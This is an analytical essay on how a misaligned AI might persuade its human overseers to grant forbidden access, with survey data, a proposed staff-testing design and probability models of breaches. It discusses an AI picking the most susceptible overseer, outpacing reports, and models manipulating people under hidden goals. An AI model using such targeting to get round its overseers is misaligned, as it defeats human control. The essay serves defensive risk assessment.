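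Expert opinions about AI can vary widely. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked some respondents how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be such a system. The median researcher said 1%, but the mean was 12.5%, because at least a quarter of the researchers said 10% or more.

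An AI asking for fewer restrictions could appeal to an overseer's belief that AIs might have feelings, though a person can hold that belief without being easy to persuade. In the same survey, 29% of researchers agreed that if they were confident an AI had subjective experience, it should be free to act without being under others' control. Many of the researchers may never oversee an AI system, and their views may have changed since 2024.

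Expert guesses about persuasion itself are no more precise. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, the eight researchers' answers averaged 20 to 30 percentage points, but their individual answers for a single case ranged from under 5 to over 30.

### Why the tail might be thinner

Employers choose their overseers, and that selection could exclude some of the most susceptible people. A background check might reveal debts or a history of breaking rules, but it is less likely to reveal a tendency to give in to persuasive arguments. Research on fraud victims has found few characteristics that predict compliance well.

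Expertise should help more, at least when an expert can check what the AI claims. One security engineer at Anthropic described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone less experienced might have missed the problem. Dreksler and colleagues' survey suggests that expertise may affect typical people more than extreme ones. The median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public, but the researchers' mean was only about a quarter lower than the public's.

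Training is the easiest of these protections to test. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 274 people to watch a video about the history of AI or take a roughly 15-minute tutorial in which they played a language model being trained. A chatbot then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, give it money for no particular cause or choose a featured hotel. People who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

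Even if training reduced everyone's odds of complying by 42%, the most susceptible people would still be fairly susceptible. Someone with a 1% chance of complying would have a 0.6% chance after training, while someone with a 50% chance would still have a 37% chance. The experiment doesn't show whether the tutorial helped the most susceptible people more or less than others. Scores on an AI literacy questionnaire didn't predict who would comply, so an employer probably couldn't use such a questionnaire to find its most susceptible overseers.

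### Why the tail might be thicker

Overseers can spend far more time with an AI than participants in experiments do. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, the length of about 86 of the 14-minute conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Little of that time involves persuasion, but it gives users many chances to learn that the AI is usually right.

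One Anthropic engineer compared this growing trust to using Google Maps, first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually even for the daily commute. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy. That trust is mostly earned, but it makes overseers less likely to notice the rare request they should refuse.

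People who work with an AI may also talk less to their colleagues. One Anthropic employee said that 80–90% of their questions now go to Claude. An overseer who no longer discusses problems with colleagues has fewer chances to be told that a request looks odd.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If overseers showed these signs at the same weekly rate as users, there would be about a 53% chance that at least one person on a staff of 500 showed them in a given week.

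That figure is very uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a system for detecting such rare conversations will produce some false positives. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false positives would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, but about 7.5% if each week's group were random. ChatGPT's users are also not a sample of overseers, and someone who is fond of a chatbot may still refuse to break a rule for it.

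Other research links attachment to heavy use. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could have caused those outcomes, or people who were already struggling could have used ChatGPT more.

*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute that gives better evidence about cause and effect. For a month, 3,500 people used AI systems that differed in how strongly they encouraged a personal relationship. People came to seek the AI's company more but enjoy it less. They became most attached to systems that encouraged a relationship only moderately, so people may become attached to an AI even if it doesn't seem especially affectionate.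 The trial did not test whether attached people were more willing to break rules.

### The LaMDA case

Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, is the best-known example of an employee acting on a belief about an AI. According to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022), he began talking to LaMDA, a Google chatbot, in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. He came to believe it was sentient and published transcripts of their conversations in June 2022. Google placed him on leave and later fired him, as Bove (2023) reported in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*.

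Lemoine's belief also led him to act on LaMDA's behalf. He said the chatbot had asked him to get it an attorney and that he had invited an attorney to his house to talk to LaMDA (Lodewick, 2022, *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google said it had suspended him for leaking confidential information and for a series of provocative actions, including trying to hire a lawyer (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*).

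If Lemoine's account is right, he did something LaMDA had asked for and Google objected, which is close to a breach. But there is no sign that LaMDA asked him to publish the transcripts, and he didn't give it access to anything new. He had also told Google's executives about his concerns, so he wasn't hiding what he believed.

Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) reports Google's statement that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made such a claim. If "hundreds" meant 500, the rate would be 0.2%, but one case in 500 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%. Even that range may be misleading, because other employees may have had similar beliefs and kept quiet. The case also became famous because it was so unusual, so a fair count would include staff at other companies who talked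 to similar chatbots and made no such claim.

This case shows that technical knowledge and a job testing AI don't always prevent such reactions, even with a chatbot much less capable than today's, but one case can't establish how common they are. If an experiment on those hundreds of employees had reported only the average effect, it would probably have been close to zero.

### Why one request per person is not enough

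To measure the most susceptible overseers, researchers need to give each overseer more than one request. Suppose they test 1,000 people whose average compliance probability is 1%. Everyone could have a 1% chance of complying, or 20 people could each have a 50% chance while the rest never comply. The table shows how many people we would expect to comply with every request they receive in each case, if each person's answers are independent.

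| Requests per person | Everyone at 1% | 20 people at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 0.1 | 5 |
| Three | 0.001 | 2.5 |

If researchers make one request of each person, they would expect ten people to comply whether a few are highly susceptible or everyone is equally susceptible, and testing more people wouldn't help them tell which is true. If they make two requests of each person, they would expect five people to comply twice if a few are highly susceptible, but almost certainly nobody if everyone is equally susceptible.

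Researchers can estimate only the average of p from a single request to each person. If they make two requests, the share of people who comply both times estimates the average of p², and subtracting the square of the average of p gives the variance. A third request adds the average of p³, and so on. These higher averages give more information about the tail, but they depend on the few people who comply many times, so researchers need a large sample to estimate them well.

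### A test that could measure the tail

A better test would give each overseer perhaps eight to twelve forbidden requests over several months, mixed in with legitimate ones. The requests should differ, since different people fall for different ones. Researchers would randomize the order and the versions each person receives. Some forbidden requests should come without any persuasion, to show how often people break the rule anyway.

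Researchers should measure an action, such as whether the overseer changes a permission in a realistic copy of the company's system. They could adapt a sequence used by Akbulut and colleagues, in which participants first agreed to something in principle and then decided whether to commit money. An overseer could first approve a request in principle and then decide whether to grant the access. Researchers should also record whether the overseer reports the request, since reporting can matter as much as compliance.

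A person's raw results would be too noisy to take literally. Someone who complies with one request out of one has a raw rate of 100%, but probably isn't certain to comply next time. Researchers can correct for this by moving each person's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. If a beta distribution with parameters a and b describes the group, the estimate is

estimated p = (a + times complied) / (a + b + requests received)

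For the curve fitted to clicks at the company Lain and colleagues studied, a is about 0.9 and b is about 15.1. Someone who clicked on four of eight emails would have an estimated p of about 20%, compared with a raw rate of 50%. Someone who clicked on none of the eight would have an estimated p of 3.8% instead of zero.

The sum a + b is the number of requests at which a person's own record counts as much as the group average. It is about 16 for those phishing emails, but would be only about three for wrong advice in the quiz by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, where people differed more consistently. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true value for overseers, so a small pilot study should come first.

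Shrinkage gives a better estimate for each person, but it makes the group look too uniform. On the phishing curve, the true compliance probabilities have a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. With eight emails per person, the raw rates would have a standard deviation of about 9.7 points, and the shrunken estimates only about 3.2. Researchers who want to describe the tail should therefore use the fitted distribution and publish its quantiles, such as the compliance probability that 10% or 1% of overseers exceed. They should give an uncertainty range for each quantile and report different kinds of request separately.

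The test also needs many participants, because a small sample can easily miss the few people who are highly susceptible. If one overseer in 500 is highly susceptible, a sample of 125 people has only a 22% chance of including one, however many requests each person receives. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 people. Few AI companies could supply that many overseers, so several would probably have to pool their results.

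### When nobody complies

Suppose researchers make one attempt on each of 1,000 people and nobody complies. That sounds reassuring, but the true average could still be above zero. The largest average that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that would produce no compliance 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%

If an AI persuades none of the people tested, dividing three by the number tested gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the average success rate. For 1,000 people, that bound is 0.3%. If the AI then approached each of 500 staff once, and each independently had a 0.3% chance of complying, the chance that everyone refused would be 0.997^500, or about 22%. The experiment would therefore be compatible with up to a 78% chance of a breach.

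| People tested, none complying | Highest plausible average p | Highest plausible chance of a breach among 500 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 3% |

These figures, including the 78%, are upper limits, and the actual risk could be zero. To lower the limit for 500 staff to 10%, researchers would need to test about 14,200 people and have all of them refuse. The limits also assume that the participants resemble the staff and that the requests are as persuasive as a real AI's would be. If either assumption is wrong, testing more people won't correct the error.

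An organisation that tests its own staff avoids the problem of unrepresentative participants, but one test is weak evidence. If all 500 employees refuse one request each, the chance that at least one of them would comply with a similar request next time could still be as high as 95%. After ten rounds in which everyone refused, the limit would be 26%, provided the rounds were independent and equally persuasive. This limit holds however unevenly susceptibility is spread across the staff.

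High susceptibility is even harder to rule out for individual employees. Based on their own record alone, someone who has refused eight requests in a row could still have a compliance probability of up to 31%. Giving everyone a handful of tests therefore can't show that an organisation has no highly susceptible overseers.

### Using AI systems as test subjects

Language models could take part in as many tests as researchers wanted, without any risk to employees. But they may respond very differently from people. Fan and colleagues compared their results with an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to get money from another. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57%, while 32.4% of people in Fan and colleagues' control group agreed to pay.

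The comparison is rough because the control group's 133 people were divided among three scenarios, so the true rate for people asked for money could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, which probably made them more willing to pay. If so, simulated subjects overstate real compliance by more than the difference between the two figures.

A simulation could get the average right but the tail wrong, because simulated engineers may not differ from one another as real ones do. Gausen argues that automated tests can detect whether a model tries to influence people, but not how it affects them, because that depends on the person, the length of contact and the setting. Simulated subjects are still useful for finding badly worded requests before anyone sends them to staff. They could also help choose which kinds of argument to test on people.

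### Testing staff without creating a list of targets

Tests on real people may be less accurate when researchers are honest with participants. Fan and colleagues told participants that the scenarios were simulated and asked them to act as if the scenarios were real, which is fair to participants but may change what they do. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm to measure manipulation, so their experiments allowed only minor harm. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the experiment, read a text and had to take a comprehension quiz.

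Employees need more protection than paid volunteers, because they may not feel free to refuse and could reasonably fear losing their jobs if they fail. An employer could ask for consent to occasional tests on unannounced dates, run them on a copy of its system where no request can do damage, and promise not to punish anyone for the results. Staff who expect tests will probably be warier than usual, but if the testing is permanent, that wariness will be part of their normal behavior and the results will still reflect how they work.

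Researchers should not run some experiments even if participants consent. Encouraging an employee to become attached to a chatbot, for example, could cause harm that explaining the experiment afterwards would not undo. Researchers could instead study whether people who already feel attached to an AI respond differently, although this would provide weaker evidence of cause and effect.

Like phishing records, the results could help an AI choose its targets. They would also show which arguments had worked. A criminal who stole the results could use them in the same way.

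A list of susceptible employees would also be unfair to many of the people on it. Suppose an organisation gives 500 staff eight tests each and lists everyone who fails at least three. If staff susceptibility follows the phishing curve, the list would have about 14 names, but only about five of those people would have a compliance probability above 20%. The list would miss about ten of the roughly 15 employees above that level. Moving the listed people to other jobs would penalise some of them for bad luck and leave most of the highly susceptible overseers in place.

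The organisation can learn how large its tail of highly susceptible overseers is without knowing their names. Independent researchers could hold the individual records, give the employer only the quantiles and reporting rates, and delete the link to people's names once the analysis is finished. They could tell employees their own results privately. They should avoid publishing results for small teams, because colleagues could easily work out who was the most susceptible member of a team of four.

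## A combined estimate for a staff of 200

Nobody has measured how often overseers grant forbidden requests from an AI, so any combined estimate has to use invented inputs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the same difficulty across AI risks, where historical data is lacking and it is hard to model how one step in a scenario depends on another. An invented example can show which inputs matter most, but not how large the risk is.

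Suppose an organisation draws 200 overseers at random from one of two populations. In population A, everyone has a 0.1% chance of complying with any given attempt. In population B, each person has a 1% chance of being susceptible. Susceptible people comply with 10% of attempts, and everyone else always refuses. The average compliance probability is 0.1% in both populations. The figures assume that an AI is trying to cause a breach, that people's answers don't affect one another, and that a person's earlier answers don't affect later ones.

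| What happens | Chance of a breach in A | Chance of a breach in B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on each person | 1 − 0.999^200 = 18% | 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^200 = 18% |
| Twenty attempts on each person | 1 − 0.999^4,000 = 98% | 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.878)^200 = 83% |
| Twenty attempts on the most susceptible person only | 1 − 0.999^20 = 2.0% | 0.866 × 0.878 = 76% |
| The same, but each attempt has a 10% chance of a report that stops the AI | 0.0099 × 0.881 = 0.9% | 0.866 × 0.494 = 43% |
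| The same, but two people must comply | 0.0087² = 0.008% | 0.595 × 0.494² = about 15% |

In the last column, 87.8% is the chance that a susceptible person complies at least once in twenty attempts (1 − 0.9^20), and 49.4% is the chance that they do so before reporting the AI. The 86.6% figure is the chance that a staff of 200 includes at least one susceptible person, and 59.5% is the chance that it includes at least two.

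*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines probabilities in the same two ways, one for steps that must all succeed and one for alternative paths where any one is enough.

### Why the two populations come apart

If an AI tries everyone in a randomly drawn staff once, the chance of at least one success is 18% in both populations, because it depends only on the average susceptibility. With twenty attempts on each person, the expected number of successes is four in both populations. Those four could come from anyone in A, but in B they come only from the susceptible people, of whom there are two on average. Many of the successes in B are therefore with someone who has already complied, and about 3,960 of the 4,000 attempts go to people who would never agree.

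The risk in population B cannot exceed 87%, however long the AI persists, because 13% of staffs of this size (0.99^200) contain nobody who would ever comply. This limit rises with the size of the staff, from 39% for 50 overseers to 99% for 500. Population A has no such limit, since everyone in it would eventually comply.

When the AI approaches only the most susceptible person, it makes 20 attempts instead of 4,000. That cuts the risk in A from 98% to 2%, but in B only from 83% to 76%. The seven-point drop in B comes from staffs with several susceptible people, because the AI no longer tries the others. The 76% is an average over staffs with no susceptible people, where the risk is zero, and staffs with at least one, where it is 88%. An organisation that hasn't tested its staff doesn't know which kind it has.

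When people can report the AI's attempts, the outcome depends on whether compliance or a report comes first. In A, a report is a hundred times as likely as compliance, and the chance of at least one report within twenty attempts is 88%. In B, the susceptible person is equally likely to comply or to report, so the AI succeeds before being reported about half the time.

For the last row, the AI makes up to twenty attempts on the most susceptible person and, if that succeeds, up to twenty on the next most susceptible. A report from either person stops the AI. The rule fully protects the 27% of staffs that have exactly one susceptible person. In staffs with more than one, the AI has to persuade each of two people before that person reports it. The 15% risk applies if the AI chooses both people. If the organisation picked the second person at random, the risk would be about 0.1%. If the AI chose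 both but half the time the second person just went along with the first, it would be 29%.

### The share of susceptible people

The next table varies the share of susceptible people in B. They still comply with 10% of attempts, so the average compliance probability changes too.

| Share who are susceptible | One attempt on each person, no reporting | Most susceptible person, 10% reporting | Two people must comply, 10% reporting |
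|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| 1% | 18% | 43% | 15% |
| 2% | 33% | 49% | 22% |
| 5% | 63% | 49% | 24% |

The share of susceptible people matters a great deal below about 1%, because many staffs then have no susceptible person at all. Above 2%, it makes almost no difference to an AI that can pick its target, since that AI needs only one susceptible person, but an AI that approaches everyone once becomes more likely to succeed as the share rises.

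If the average stays at 0.1%, the chance of success is highest when the share of susceptible people is neither very large nor very small. If 10% of people each complied with 1% of attempts, twenty attempts on the most susceptible person would succeed at least once 18% of the time without reporting. If 0.2% of people each complied with half of all attempts, the figure would be 33%, because two-thirds of staffs would have no such person. The 76% in population B is almost the highest figure possible for a staff of 200 with this average, if the population is split into people who sometimes comply and people who never do, so B's figures shouldn't be taken as typical.

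Even so, someone who knew only the 0.1% average and assumed everyone was equally susceptible would put the targeted risk at 2%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which captures uncertainty about the average but not variation across the population. They expect it to understate the total risk when extreme cases account for much of that risk, and they recommend modelling those cases separately.

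The 10% compliance probability could also be far too high. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. If susceptible people complied with 1% of attempts instead of 10%, the 43% would fall to 7% and the 15% to 0.4%.

### The reporting rate

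As in the earlier examples, reporting does most against an AI that doesn't know whom to approach.

| Chance of a report per attempt | One attempt on each person, A or B | Most susceptible person in B | Two people must comply in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 76% | 46% |
| 1% | 8% | 71% | 40% |
| 5% | 2% | 55% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% | 43% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 29% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 14% | 2% |

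A 10% reporting rate cuts the risk from one attempt on each person by a factor of 18, but cuts the risk from a well-chosen target by slightly less than half. If the AI wrote to all 200 people at once, the risk from trying each person would stay close to 18%. In the phishing experiment by Rozema and Davis, the median report arrived after 21 minutes, which is more than enough time for an AI to send 200 messages.

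The 10% reporting rate is the least arbitrary input, since two large phishing experiments found averages just below it. But the rate varied with the message. The eight emails that Lain and colleagues studied drew between 832 and 2,538 reports each, or about 6% to 17% of recipients. The 43% estimate would rise to 53% at the low end of that range and fall to 32% at the high end.

Organisations may be able to raise the reporting rate. Lain and colleagues found that employees who learned they had correctly reported a phishing email reported more emails than those who got no such confirmation. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the feedback, because the second group included people who had only reported harmless emails and so may have been less attentive from the start.

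In a targeted attempt, only the target's reporting rate matters. If susceptible people reported 2% of attempts and everybody else reported 10%, the organisation's average would still be 9.9%, but the 43% estimate would rise to 67%. This is a realistic concern because, at the company Lain and colleagues studied, the job group that fell for the most phishing emails also reported the fewest.

### How well the AI can identify its target

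So far we have assumed that the AI knows who is most susceptible. Suppose instead that it relies on a signal, such as a person's writing style, that flags every susceptible person but also wrongly flags some others. It then picks one flagged person at random and makes up to twenty attempts. If two people must comply, it picks two.

| Share of other staff wrongly flagged | People flagged, on average | No reporting | 10% reporting | 10% reporting, two people must comply |
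|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 76% | 43% | 15% |
| 1% | 4 | 43% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 12 | 15% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 42 | 4% | 2% | 0.06% |
| All | 200 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The risk with reporting falls from 43% to 8% if the signal wrongly flags even one person in twenty, because susceptible people are so rare that most of the dozen people it flags are not susceptible. With no signal, the AI does worse in B than in A, where twenty attempts on anybody succeed 2% of the time.

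If nobody reported it, an AI with a list of twelve names could work through the whole list and reach the same 83% chance of success as if it had approached everyone twenty times. With a 10% reporting rate, it would do best to ask each person on the list once before asking anyone again, but its chance would be only about 14%. Poor information about targets is therefore a serious obstacle only when something else, such as reporting, limits how many attempts the AI can make.

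Real signals may be weaker than any in the table. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had clicked on one phishing email were about twice as likely as others to click on the next. If a signal only doubled the chance that the AI's target was susceptible, from 1% to 2%, twenty attempts without reporting would succeed 1.8% of the time.

In population B, past behaviour looks much more useful than that. Nobody outside the susceptible group ever complies, so a single earlier failure proves that a person is susceptible. If the AI could read the results of eight realistic tests for each overseer, it would find such a person in 68% of staffs, and its chance of a breach would be 60% without reporting or 34% with it. Real workforces don't split into two such distinct groups, and some people with a failure on record would just have been unlucky.

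### An AI that is trying

Each of these percentages is the chance of a breach if an AI makes such an effort. To estimate the chance of a breach in a given year, an organisation would have to multiply by the chance that an AI makes the effort that year. If that chance were 1%, the 43% would become 0.43%.

There is little basis for choosing that number. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions the July test involving a software maintainer, but adds that such examples don't show how effective AI influence would be. One incident also doesn't show how often an AI would try to influence people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty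 after incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers far more than persuasion and isn't a probability.

In most experiments on manipulation, researchers give the model a goal. In the public policy conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. The second result suggests that a model with a goal will sometimes manipulate people without being told to, but the experiment didn't measure how often a model would adopt such a goal by itself.

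### If people's answers are not independent

Overseers who hear the same argument may all find it convincing or all find it weak. Suppose that the AI has a good case half the time, when susceptible people comply with 20% of attempts, and a bad one the other half, when they comply with none. The average is still 0.1%, but the risks in population B change:

| What happens in B | Independent answers | Same good or bad case for everyone |
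|---|---|---|
| One attempt on each person | 18% | 16% |
| Twenty attempts on each person | 83% | 43% |
| Twenty attempts on the most susceptible person | 76% | 43% |
| The same, with 10% reporting | 43% | 29% |
| The same, but two people must comply | 15% | 13% |

The estimates in the three middle rows fall the most, because persistence doesn't help the AI when its case is bad. The first row hardly changes, because the AI asks each person only once. The last row also hardly changes, because a second approval removes only a little over half of the remaining risk when both people hear the same case, compared with about two-thirds when they judge independently. An argument good enough to persuade the first person is more likely to persuade the second.
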